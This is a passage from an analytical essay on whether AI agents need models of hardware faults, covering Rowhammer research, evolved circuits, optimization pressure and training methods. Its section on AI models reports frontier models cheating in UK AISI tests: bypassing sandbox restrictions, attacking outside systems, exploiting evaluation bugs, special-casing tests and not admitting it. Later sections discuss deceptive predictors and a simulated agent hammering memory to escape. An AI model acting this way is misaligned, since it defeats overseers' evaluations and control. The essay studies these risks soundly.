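read: (location, memory) → distribution over (value, memory)

write: (location, value, memory) → distribution over memories

Every access can now change other locations with some probability. The rules for arithmetic, branches and loops stay the same. A component called a fault kernel supplies the probabilities, under four assumptions:

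- Faults occur only when the program reads or writes.
- Each access can corrupt only a limited set of "victim" locations.
- The probabilities depend on the victims and the current memory, but not on earlier accesses.
- The same probabilities apply throughout the run.

For example, suppose a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever. Under the usual rules, x stays 1. If x and y are in adjacent memory rows, each access to y can corrupt x under the new rules, so the probability that x is still 1 falls with every loop.

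Berger and Naseredini use their rules to analyse a known defence that leaves unused guard rows between the rows that hold data. They consider a program that uses only a protected set of locations, where no access to one of them can disturb another. They prove that after any number of steps, the protected memory, the remaining instructions and the sequence of accesses are exactly what they would be without faults.

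The proof compares a run with faults to a run without them, one step at a time. If the protected memories agree before a step, both runs read the same values and take the same action. Any fault lands outside the protected set, so the protected memories still agree afterwards. The result holds for any flip probabilities, even if every access corrupts every victim. The proof was checked with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. A further theorem shows that under these conditions Rowhammer cannot create new leaks of secret data, although a program that openly copies a secret still reveals it.

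To use this theorem, an agent needs to know only how far a disturbance can reach. The model leaves out cell refreshes, changes in a chip's behaviour over time, the real layout of rows, and how disturbance builds up over many accesses. Although Rowhammer works by repetition, Berger and Naseredini expect the proof to extend to kernels that depend on past accesses, because it requires only that faults stay among the victims. But the model can't be used to work out how many reads are safe. Manufacturers don't publish the row layout, so someone must measure the reach of disturbances on each device.

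The disturbance reaches much farther than engineers thought. Berger and Naseredini describe it as negligible beyond a few rows. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, found that repeatedly opening one row can flip bits in as many as 3,072 rows, because rows in three adjoining blocks of a chip share bitlines. They found the effect in chips from all three major manufacturers. If each block has 1,024 rows, a layout that satisfied the theorem could use only one row in every 2,048. Refreshing usually restores the cells before they flip. Only one tested module had flips within the standard refresh interval, though newer chips tended to fail sooner.

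The number of openings that a row can withstand also varies over time. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured this threshold up to 100,000 times for the same row. It changed unpredictably, and for one row the highest value was 3.5 times the lowest. In another case, the lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements. *HARE* (2026) reports a similar result for a whole memory module, whose lowest threshold appeared in round 1,539 of 2,000. This variation doesn't affect the theorem about guard rows, which holds for any probabilities, but it means that a fault model with a fixed threshold will sometimes classify an unsafe number of openings as safe.

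Researchers have so far been able to summarize each new effect. For Rowhammer they counted how often a row is opened, for RowPress they added how long it stays open, and for ColumnDisturb they added the shared bitlines. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) proposes defences against ColumnDisturb. The premise is therefore well supported for known leaks, but an agent relying on it has no protection against undiscovered ones.

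### Voting computers and hardware exploits

In a discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* on the AI Alignment Forum, one participant asked whether very capable AIs could make computers unhackable despite vulnerabilities like Rowhammer, which "violate the logical chip invariants". An engineer replied that such exploits are less decisive in arguments about security than people think. A Rowhammer attacker must know the target's exact hardware and software, get the target to run the attacker's code, and keep that code running without interruption for minutes or days. The target must also survive random bit flips without crashing.

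According to the engineer, this kind of attack also fails against three separate computers that compare their states and vote, because it would have to succeed in the same way on at least two of them at once. If each computer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a particular wrong result, the chance that two or more will share it is about three in a million.

Engineers can protect an agent from faulty hardware without telling it. Meta tests every machine in its fleet every 45 to 60 days, and also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work. The programs on those machines need no information about either kind of test.

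These protections have gaps. Error-correcting memory repairs stored bits but not wrong calculations. If a defective adder returns 58 instead of 42, the memory stores 58 with valid check bits. Berger and Naseredini also note that attackers have bypassed the Rowhammer defences built into memory chips by using more complicated access patterns.

A fault that appears only with certain inputs, as one did on a ByteDance GPU, can escape testing because no test can try every input. Voting among three computers would still catch such a fault if the other two were working correctly. ByteDance's SDCHunter catches these faults in a similar way, by comparing two groups of machines.

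Voting can fail when the computers share a fault. Three processors with the same design error can return the same wrong answer to the same input, making the vote unanimous. The same can happen with three servers that run code from the same faulty compiler, or load the same weights from a training run that a faulty GPU corrupted. Adding more identical computers does not help with these common-mode failures. ColumnDisturb is less of a problem for voting because, although many chips share the weakness, the weakest cells differ from chip to chip, so three affected computers would probably disagree and reveal that something was wrong.

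The engineer's argument is convincing for a system like a satellite, which can run fixed code on redundant hardware. It is weaker for an agent on a rented server that runs programs from many sources. Even when voting works, the agent can ignore its hardware only because an engineer with a fault model installed three computers instead of one.

### The price of more detail

Measuring hardware in detail can be very slow. Olgun and colleagues estimate that 94,467 measurements of a single row take about 9.5 seconds, so measuring every row in a bank of 262,144 rows that many times would take about 29 days. Since thresholds change unpredictably, even these measurements would not guarantee finding the lowest one. The agent cannot calculate the thresholds from physics either, because the physical cause of the variation is still unknown.

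Using a safety margin is much simpler than modelling the hardware in detail. Engineers can set a Rowhammer defence to act after 10% fewer row openings than the lowest number measured to cause a bit flip, and rely on error-correcting memory for the remaining flips. In the team's evaluation, one such defence reduced performance by 5.9% with a 10% margin and by 45% with a 50% margin. The team does not guarantee that either margin prevents every error.

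Knowing more about the hardware sometimes improves performance. Yüksel and colleagues calculated that refreshing all of a future chip's memory often enough to stop ColumnDisturb would reduce a system's throughput by 42.1%. Refreshing only the rows at risk would avoid 70.5% of that loss, leaving a reduction of about 12%. To do this, a memory controller needs to know which rows an access can disturb, but it can use that information without simulating electrons.

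Having no fault model can also waste time and computation. ByteDance's engineers used to assume that strange results came from software, and often spent days or weeks looking for bugs before they suspected a GPU. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if a defect shows up in one replay out of 10,000, finding it by rerunning the work takes as much computation as training about three complete models. Their tool slows training by 3% during its initial search, and it cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. It needs no information about the physical cause of a defect. Whether an agent should run such checks depends on how serious its mistakes would be.

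### Neurons, tiredness and drink

People reason well without modelling their neurons. Someone adding 19 and 23 does not think about ion channels, and people did arithmetic for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. Defenders of the adequacy view can cite this as evidence that a reasoner needs no theory of its own hardware, even when that hardware is far more error-prone than a computer's.

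People know that their reasoning sometimes fails. They learn that they make more mistakes when they are tired, and that drink slows their reactions and makes them overconfident, so they check a tax return again in the morning or arrange a lift home before a party. These rules amount to a fault model that contains no biology. A driver who trusted their own judgement equally before and after six drinks would be dangerous, and a rule against driving after drinking would help them more than a course in neuroscience.

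Drink impairs the judgement a person needs to notice its effects, so it is safer to set a rule about driving in advance or have a friend hold the car keys. An agent on a failing processor has a similar problem, because the same processor may run its self-checks. A second opinion helps in both cases, but it does not help with every error. If arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, three people will probably all misjudge them, so it is more useful to measure the lines than to ask more people.

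The comparison between human tiredness and hardware faults is imperfect because people get tired every day and can learn from it, while most agents encounter hardware faults too rarely to learn rules for handling them from their own experience.

The human case therefore supports a minimal fault model more than no model at all. The adequacy argument as a whole is likewise strong against the claim that an agent must model device physics, since guard rows and comparisons between GPUs both work without it, but weak against the claim that an agent must keep a fault model, because each of these protections depends on someone having one. An agent can leave the fault model to its engineers only while it uses the hardware in ways they planned for.

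A fault model that lists only known leaks can miss others. An agent with a complete list from 2024 would have given ColumnDisturb a probability of zero, and Meta acknowledges that its detection methods still leave "unknown unknowns". The list therefore needs a general entry for errors with unknown causes. With that entry, a warehouse agent whose records kept showing 16 missing crates could also store its next total on a second machine and compare the two copies before hiring a guard.

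## Whether strong optimization finds gaps in the hardware model

A leak that almost never affects ordinary programs can still decide the outcome of a search. A search tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so if a rare physical effect raises the score, the search tends to keep a candidate that benefits from it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score, and trying more candidates is one way to increase it. On the blind-spot view, a search under enough pressure will find whatever the agent's hardware model leaves out.

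Whether strong optimization finds gaps in the hardware model depends on how the agent scores candidates. Suppose the warehouse agent wants a faster version of its ordering program, and its memory contains the defective cell that always reads as 1. One candidate skips the instruction that sets a certain flag to 1. Because the flag is stored in the defective cell, the program still orders the right trucks, and it finishes slightly sooner. If the agent scores candidates by running them on its own computer, this one beats the version that sets the flag. The agent adopts it without knowing about the defect, and the program fails as soon as it runs on another computer.

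If the agent instead scores candidates inside a model of an abstract machine, the skipped instruction leaves the flag at 0, the orders come out wrong, and the agent rejects the candidate. The agent cannot aim for an effect that its model lacks, but it can still exploit errors in the model, or choose a candidate that scores well in the model and happens to cause trouble on the real device. If the model does include a hardware effect, the agent can search for candidates that use it, so a better hardware model also gives an agent more ways to exploit its hardware.

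### The chance that the winner uses a leak

Suppose that a fraction p of all candidates use a leak, and that on the device these always score higher than the others. If a search draws N candidates independently and keeps the best, the winner is free of leaks only if all N candidates are, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the winner uses a leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, this chance is 0.1% for a thousand candidates, 50% for about 693,000, and over 99.99% for ten million. If the search runs inside a model that lacks the leak, using the leak brings no advantage. The winner then has about a one-in-a-million chance of using it, however many candidates the search tries, unless high-scoring candidates are more likely to use it for some other reason.

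The formula fails if a leak gives only a small advantage, because an excellent ordinary candidate will usually win. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the leak adds a fixed bonus. Among ten million candidates, about ten use the leak, and they compete with the best of the others, which typically scores more than five standard deviations above average.

| Bonus from the leak | Chance that the winner uses it |
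|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.01% |
| 3 standard deviations | 11% |
| 5 standard deviations | 98% |

The candidates must also be independent. If ten million candidates consist of 10,000 groups of near-copies, the search has made only 10,000 separate attempts, and the chance given by the original formula falls to 1%.

The fraction p can change during a search. An evolutionary search makes new candidates by altering earlier winners, so once a candidate benefits from a leak, later candidates are more likely to use it. This works only if partial use of the leak improves the score. If a leak needs 100 yes-or-no settings to be right and getting 99 of them right gains nothing, a random candidate has about one chance in 10^30 of using it, and ten million attempts will almost certainly miss it.

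Testing on more than one computer also lowers p. If each additional computer exposes 90% of the remaining leaks, testing every candidate on ten computers instead of one reduces p from one in a million to one in 10^15. But these tests can't expose a leak that all ten computers share.

### Safeguards that look like waste

A search can also cause trouble without gaining anything from a leak. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes that people value, in a world where all of these attributes compete for limited resources. Its first theorem states that if the objective strictly increases with every attribute it includes, and the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the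 freed resources to raise an included one, so the state would not be final.

Under further conditions, another theorem guarantees that, for any level of true utility, optimization will end below that level if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

These theorems are about values missing from an objective. They apply to physics missing from a hardware model only if the missing quantity competes with something the score rewards. Neutron strikes don't meet this condition, because no program runs faster when more neutrons hit the hardware. The charge in memory cells competes with speed, because restoring it takes time that the computer could spend on reads and writes. Suppose an agent can set its own memory refresh rate and is scored on how fast its programs run. If its model includes the time that refreshes take but not the charge that cells lose between them, refreshes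 only slow programs down in the model, so the best setting there is the lowest rate allowed.

Computing a sum twice to catch errors has the same weakness. On an abstract machine the two results always agree, so the second calculation has no purpose. Ordinary compilers remove redundant calculations for this reason, so programmers who want the check have to prevent the compiler from deleting it.

A model is therefore especially risky when it includes the drawbacks of a safeguard but not its benefit. Engineers can limit the damage without correcting the model, for example by using a memory controller that enforces a minimum refresh rate. In the theorem's terms, this raises b_k to a safe level.

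### Extreme candidates

Demski and Garrabrant describe a related danger as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In "extremal Goodhart", a score tracks the real goal among typical candidates, but strong optimization selects candidates far outside the typical range, where the score no longer tracks the goal. This failure may not appear under weak optimization.

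A hardware model that engineers have checked only on ordinary programs can fail this way, because the candidate it rates as fastest may use memory much more intensively than any program they tested. That candidate might hammer a row of memory on the real device even though doing so doesn't improve its score. Leaks would then be much more common among the top candidates than among all candidates. However, a program with an extreme score doesn't always use the hardware in an extreme way. For example, a program can be exceptionally good at fitting crates into trucks and still read its memory in an ordinary way.

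Quantilization, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss as a formal version of not optimizing too hard, is one way to limit the optimization pressure. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of candidates and picks one at random from the top fraction f. If a fraction p of the candidates in the trusted distribution use leaks, the chosen candidate uses one with probability at most p/f, because at worst all of those candidates are in the top fraction. This bound holds even if the agent does not know what the leaks are. If p is one in a million and f is 1%, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

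The guarantee disappears if the agent chooses only from the best ten-millionth of the candidates, since p/f is then 10. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. This is easier to answer for hardware than for most goals, because engineers can use programs that already run on many machines and whose failures they have counted.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) provides the clearest evidence that a search can use unmodelled physics. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the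 circuit had none. It could use only a 10-by-10 block of cells that respond within a few nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one candidate. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of the two tones and measured the average output voltage. The more the average differed between the tones, the higher the score. The algorithm kept the best string unchanged and produced 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, favoring high scorers. It ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations, over two to three weeks.

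None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Thompson wrote that the output waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked correct at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Digital designers keep gates fully on or fully off, but the algorithm had no such rule, so it could use everything the gates did in between.

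Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed, and found that it needed only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. When researchers later simulated the circuit as digital logic, the simulation never reproduced its behaviour, so a search using that model would have rejected the design.

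The experiment's measure of success also mattered. Earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1. Measuring the average voltage rewarded small improvements, so the search could reach the solution gradually.

The finished circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10 °C temperature range present during evolution, but its output flickered when a light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C or a cool breeze cooled it to 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the design was not portable to other chips either.

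The same dependence appears in newer chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit that emits pulses at a chosen frequency and copied it to three other FPGAs of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency. By contrast, a simple oscillator that the team designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz.

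A search can also use equipment outside the chip. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an experiment in which Paul Layzell, a colleague of Thompson's, tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated at a given frequency. The resulting circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up the hum from a nearby computer and passing it to the output. It would have stopped working if someone had switched that computer off.

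These searches found physical effects after testing relatively few candidates because the experimenters had removed most of the protections that hide those effects. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) points out that conventional design considers only small, constrained regions of the space of possible circuits. The evolutionary search could connect gates in loops, and no clock gave the voltages time to settle. A program on an ordinary processor can't rewire the gates or remove the clock, so a search over programs has far fewer ways to use the physics, and p is probably much smaller.

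### Searching on several chips at once

Thompson proposed making evolved circuits more robust by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He pursued this idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, the follow-up work further evolved the final population from the tone experiment on five FPGAs that differed in temperature, power supply, packaging and other conditions that affected the original circuit. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases, although nothing guaranteed that a circuit would work at every point between the tested extremes.

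In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again tested candidates under varied conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulation of this circuit behaved exactly like the real one, even though the experiment did not require the circuit to obey digital rules.

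This result favours the adequacy view. Chips of the same type differ in their exact delays and voltages, but they all implement the same logic. A search for a circuit that works on all of them therefore tends to favour circuits that rely on the logic, and the abstract description becomes accurate again. But it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the varied testing, because the clock would have made a digital solution easier anyway. Five chips of one type may also share physical effects that a simulation lacks, and testing on all five would not select against circuits that use those effects.

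### Solutions that work only in the model

Searches inside simulators can instead exploit errors in the simulated physics. Gordon and Bentley describe analog circuits that John Koza's team evolved in a detailed circuit simulator but could not build, because simulators of this kind often allow unrealistically high currents. This happened even though the simulator included much more physics than an abstract machine does. An agent that replaces its abstract model with a more detailed one may therefore be misled by new errors, particularly if it searches hard for the best plan under that model.

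One remedy is to keep the search from exploiting the simulator's errors. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* sets out conditions under which robot controllers evolved in simulation will work on real robots. The main idea is to vary the unreliable parts of the simulation at random from trial to trial, so that controllers that depend on them score badly. Another remedy, which Gordon and Bentley attribute to Adrian Stoica's team, is to test some candidates of each generation in simulation and others on real hardware. The team used this method to produce circuits that worked in both. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behaved differently in the two settings, so that the search would find gaps in the simulator.

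### Where AI models find gaps

Recent AI models often look for ways around the tasks they are given, so their behaviour shows which gaps they find in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden "flag" within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or one that the rules explicitly ban. In 475 runs per model, the cheating rate was 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus.

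At these rates, very little selection is enough to favour cheating. If someone ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times independently, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one run included an attempt to cheat. If that attempt succeeded and earned the top score, anyone who kept only the best run would keep the one that cheated. Forkast reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, including the use of bugs in the evaluation, than in any public model it had evaluated before.

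AISI found gaps in software, networks and the enforcement of rules, not in the hardware. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the common tactics as searching online for solutions, attacking systems outside the target, and probing the evaluation software for answers. GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed restrictions on the isolated environment they ran in. None of these tactics requires a computer to depart from its specification.

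This supports a rival hypothesis, that optimization exploits whichever gap is easiest to find, which is usually in the code that computes the score. Suppose a search looks for faster versions of a GPU program. One candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the timing code, one in a million exploits a hardware fault, and both kinds get the highest possible score. Only about one in a thousand of the top candidates then depends on the hardware fault. Trying more candidates produces more of both kinds but leaves their ratio unchanged, so stronger optimization alone does not shift the search towards hardware faults.

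Repairing the timing code leads the search to the hardware fault, because only candidates that depend on the fault can then get the highest score. A search through ten million candidates will almost certainly choose one of them. Something similar happened in Thompson's experiment. The equipment that measured the output voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that just connected its input to its output could earn a good score, and the search got stuck there. Thompson recalibrated the score so that such circuits earned nothing. The search could not alter the scoring program, and with this easy gap closed, it found circuits that exploited the physics of the chip.

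The hypothesis that optimization finds the easiest gaps first therefore explains why hardware leaks are absent from the recent cases, but it doesn't imply that they will stay absent as evaluators fix their software. Unlike a blind evolutionary search, a language model can choose its shortcuts using what it has read, including published work on hardware faults, so it may need far fewer than a million attempts to find one. However, AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder). Developers may therefore be able to train models to search less for gaps of every kind, as well as closing the gaps one by one.

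The recent evidence is also limited because AISI designed its tests to catch forbidden actions, and a candidate can benefit from a silent hardware fault without taking any. Asking the model would not help much either, since AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even an honest agent could fail to report a hardware leak. The warehouse agent that adopted the faster program would sincerely say that it had found a better program, and its engineers would learn otherwise only by running that program on another computer.

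## Whether training rewards effects outside the intended program

Thompson's evolutionary search could improve a physical effect because it scored each circuit by running it. Developers instead train most AI models by using the program's own equations to calculate how each weight should change, and these equations don't include electron traps or flipped bits. Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) that this method gives some protection against models that learn to exploit their hardware.

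Byrnes, who works on AI safety, considers a model that learns only to predict data and is one part of a larger AI. In most training of this kind, the answer already exists when the model guesses it. When the language model GPT-3 guessed the next word of a text in training, someone had probably written that word years before. The model therefore can't make its guess come true by influencing events, and can only guess well or corrupt the computer's record of the answer or the score, for instance through Rowhammer.

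### Inside and outside the algorithm

Each step of a computation has consequences inside the intended algorithm, such as the value it passes to the next step. Byrnes identifies these as the consequences that would be the same, and happen for the same reasons, if the algorithm ran in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. The bunker cuts the computer off from people and equipment. The encryption changes which bits the computer stores and which operations it performs, so a pattern of reads that usefully flips a bit through Rowhammer in an ordinary run would probably no longer do so.

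Every step also has consequences outside the algorithm, even if only a little heat. Byrnes asks whether those consequences help explain why the step happens. For example, a butterfly's wingbeat in Mexico might cause a tornado in Kansas, but the tornado doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped its wings. In "within-universe" processing, an operation's anticipated effects outside the algorithm never make it more likely to happen. Byrnes calls all other processing "4th-wall-breaking", after the theatre term for actors who address the audience.

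An effect can be "anticipated" without an explicit forecast. Suppose a robot moves a motor at random, receives a reward, and so makes the same movement more often. Its processing breaks the fourth wall, because the movement now happens partly due to its effect on the world. A simulated robot that learns in the same way stays within its universe. So does a program that hammers memory by accident, as long as it doesn't then hammer memory more often than chance.

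An algorithm can even predict its own internal activity without breaking the fourth wall. Byrnes imagines showing a model its own activations from the previous step and asking it to predict them along with everything else. The model stays within its intended program if it treats those activations as more data, but breaks the fourth wall if it chooses its current activations to make the next prediction easier.

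### Derivatives of the intended program

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the program. Byrnes writes f for the loss that the program should compute and F for the loss that the physical computer records. The two are normally equal, but for some weights, running the model might corrupt the processor and change the recorded number. Backpropagation computes the gradient of f, so it doesn't necessarily lead to weights that make F small.

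A model with two weights illustrates this. Let w be an ordinary weight that affects predictions, and let h affect only how intensively the model reads memory. The intended loss is:

f(w, h) = 10 + (w − 3)²

Suppose that when h is above 1, the reads sometimes flip bits in the stored loss and lower it on average. For h between 1 and 6, the average recorded loss is:

F(w, h) = f(w, h) − 2(h − 1)

Training starts with w at 0 and, by chance, h at 2. Each step changes each weight by a tenth of the slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation gives a slope of −6 for w and 0 for h, so training improves the predictions and does not change h. Numerical differentiation changes each weight slightly, runs the model again and compares the recorded losses. This gives a slope of −2 for h, so training increases the hammering.

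| | w | h | Intended loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| 20 steps of backpropagation | 2.97 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 steps of numerical differentiation | 2.97 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Trial and error has the same problem as numerical differentiation. A random change of h from 2 to 3 lowers the recorded loss from 17 to 15, so a search that keeps improvements would keep the change.

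Backpropagation gives developers this protection without extra computation. For a model with a million weights, it computes a gradient in one forward and one backward pass, while numerical differentiation needs 1,000,001 runs.

Backpropagation doesn't remove the hammering either. In the example, h stays at 2 unless something else changes it. Many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, and shrinking h by 1% per step would bring it below 1 after 69 steps. But if a larger h also improved the predictions, backpropagation would increase it, and the hammering would grow as a side effect. Byrnes acknowledges that Rowhammer could corrupt the gradient calculation too, but expects that training would not generally preserve such an error and then search for more reliable versions of it.

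The protection also applies only within a single training run. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest loss, which is trial and error even though backpropagation produced every version. If one version ends with a recorded loss of 8 because of hammering and the others end with 10, the developers will keep the one that hammers.

Effects can also return to the model as new data. In another of Byrnes's examples, people secretly monitor a model's predictions about share prices. When it repeatedly predicts a rise, they buy the shares, pushing the price up, but when it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often than its predictions of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. The model is trained on the resulting prices even though backpropagation doesn't calculate derivatives through the traders' decisions.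 Byrnes suggests either not acting on the predictions or telling the model when people have done so.

### Reaching outside without a reward

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objects that a model may try to affect the outside world even if training never rewarded it for doing so. He expects deceptive models mainly because they are simpler than the alternatives, and training may find a simpler solution first. Carlsmith explains that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm.

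Byrnes replies that simplicity and hardware can both explain the same weight. A weight might be 1.2345 because the best-scoring model happens to have that value there. The same weight might also be part of a Rowhammer strategy, in which case it would have been different on chips that aren't vulnerable to Rowhammer. The first explanation does not rule out the second, so outside effects could still be part of the reason for the weight's value.

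Byrnes also doubts that a model that affects things outside its intended program would be simpler. The case for simple deceptive models is plausible for a factory robot, which must plan ahead to replace materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself. Since it needs those abilities anyway, the simplest successful design might apply them to a very simple goal, such as making all its camera pixels white. A predictor does not need to plan real-world actions, so one without that ability should be simpler and predict just as well. Hubinger disagrees because building models and searching over strategies are useful for prediction, and planning may come with them. Byrnes had anticipated this objection and rejected it, though without "great certainty".

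This objection seems stronger for language models than for, say, a weather model, because predicting what people write about their plans requires some ability to plan. But that ability alone doesn't give a model a goal outside its program, or knowledge of how its own processing could serve one.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a reason why a predictor might never learn how its choices affect the world outside its computation. They imagine a goal-directed part of the predictor, a "subagent", that decides what the predictor should attend to. One model of the subagent's choices covers only their effects on the computation, up to the point where the prediction is complete. Another also covers the computer's effects on the rest of the planet. Both fit everything the subagent has experienced, and the first is simpler. It remains simpler even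 if the subagent knows a lot about the planet, because the second model still requires working out how each possible choice, including those the subagent never makes, would change one particular computer.

According to Cohen and Hutter, hardware side effects could change the subagent's beliefs only after one had occurred, and computers are built to make such accidents very unlikely. The faulty GPUs at ByteDance show that accidents happen during training. But the subagent could learn from an accident only if it followed from the subagent's choices and visibly affected its goal, which is much rarer than a fault that produces a wrong number.

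The argument works less well for a simulated person. Byrnes describes himself as someone who might suspect that he lives in a simulation, look for evidence, and try to break out. A predictor that models Byrnes in enough detail might simulate him performing operations that hammer the predictor's own memory, and so carry out those operations itself. The simulated Byrnes wouldn't need to discover the outside world from experience inside the predictor, because he would start with a human's suspicions about it.

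Byrnes considers this logic "pretty sound" but is mildly optimistic that it won't be a problem, because the predictor would do only limited computation before the larger AI queried it again. A capable and well-meaning AI could also learn not to emulate a hostile algorithm step by step, or to do so only in a secure sandbox. One commenter points out that hostile simulated agents might appear early in training, before the AI has learned such caution. Byrnes agrees that the outcome would depend on which came first and says he has no good way to avoid this.

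He concludes with "slight optimism" about the predictive component alone. He says he has only a low-confidence hunch that training will produce purely within-universe processing, but he is much more confident that a model with only such processing would be safe. Deep neural networks have intermediate calculations that are hard to interpret, and he is more optimistic about other kinds of predictors. He still expects the larger AI to be dangerously misaligned by default.

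### Reinforcement learning

The protection does not extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This may seem surprising, since developers use backpropagation there too. In a basic version, the update after an action a with reward R is proportional to:

R × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the model gives to the action. Backpropagation computes the gradient of log π(a), but R is a number the computer recorded, and the calculation contains no information about why it has that value. Suppose two ways of solving a task both deserve a reward of 1, stored in binary as 01. If one of them also flips the first digit, the computer records 11, which is 3, and training reinforces that solution three times as strongly whenever the model tries it.

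Reinforcement learning has become more important since Byrnes first made his argument. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) observes that because of breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, most people no longer strongly believe that scaling up prediction alone leads to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes training on tasks with checkable answers as selecting for success "by any means necessary".

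Byrnes still thought that language models got most of their abilities from prediction. In his partly invented example, the chance that a model writes a correct proof is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after it learns to predict text, and 30% after all of its reinforcement learning. Prediction therefore doubles the chance about 156 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it only about 8 times. The same 300-fold increase from reinforcement learning would raise the chance of a one-in-a-million hardware trick to about one in 3,300. More reinforcement learning could make the trick routine if the model tried it at least once and it kept working. Byrnes writes that people should worry more about deception if reinforcement learning grows enough to outweigh prediction.

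This already happens in software. A reply to Byrnes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the specific cases in a test. Anthropic attributed this to "reward hacking", meaning the model had earned rewards during reinforcement learning in ways its developers did not want. Byrnes cautions that cheating after training doesn't prove that training rewarded cheating. Training that no model could cheat might still teach a ruthless focus on results, which then leads to cheating elsewhere. If so, fixing every fault in the reward computer would not be enough to prevent cheating.

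### A utility function on fallible hardware

Some agents choose plans with a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Hardware faults can make that number wrong even if no training takes place. Suppose the warehouse agent scores delivery schedules from 0 to 1 and picks the one with the highest score. One schedule should score 0.5, but processing its description repeatedly accesses memory near the stored score and flips a bit in the score's exponent. The score becomes enormous, so the agent sends out its trucks on that schedule.

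The agent has only compared scores, one of which was wrong. It has not changed its utility function or planned an attack on its own memory. The search can't target faults because it receives only the scores, but it becomes more likely to trigger one as it tries more schedules.

The warehouse agent mistakes the state that the schedule describes for an excellent one and tries to bring it about. If the agent valued the high number itself, it would instead protect the faulty memory and score the same schedule repeatedly.

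If the agent considered in advance whether to act on corrupted scores, its evaluator would probably work normally and return a low score, since a description of that situation need not trigger the fault. The agent would then have a reason to add checks. But a simple search that keeps the highest score never evaluates that choice, and it acts on the bad schedule once it finds it. Rejecting scores above 1 would catch this error, but not a fault that changed 0.5 to 0.99. Scoring the winning schedule again on a different computer would probably catch both.

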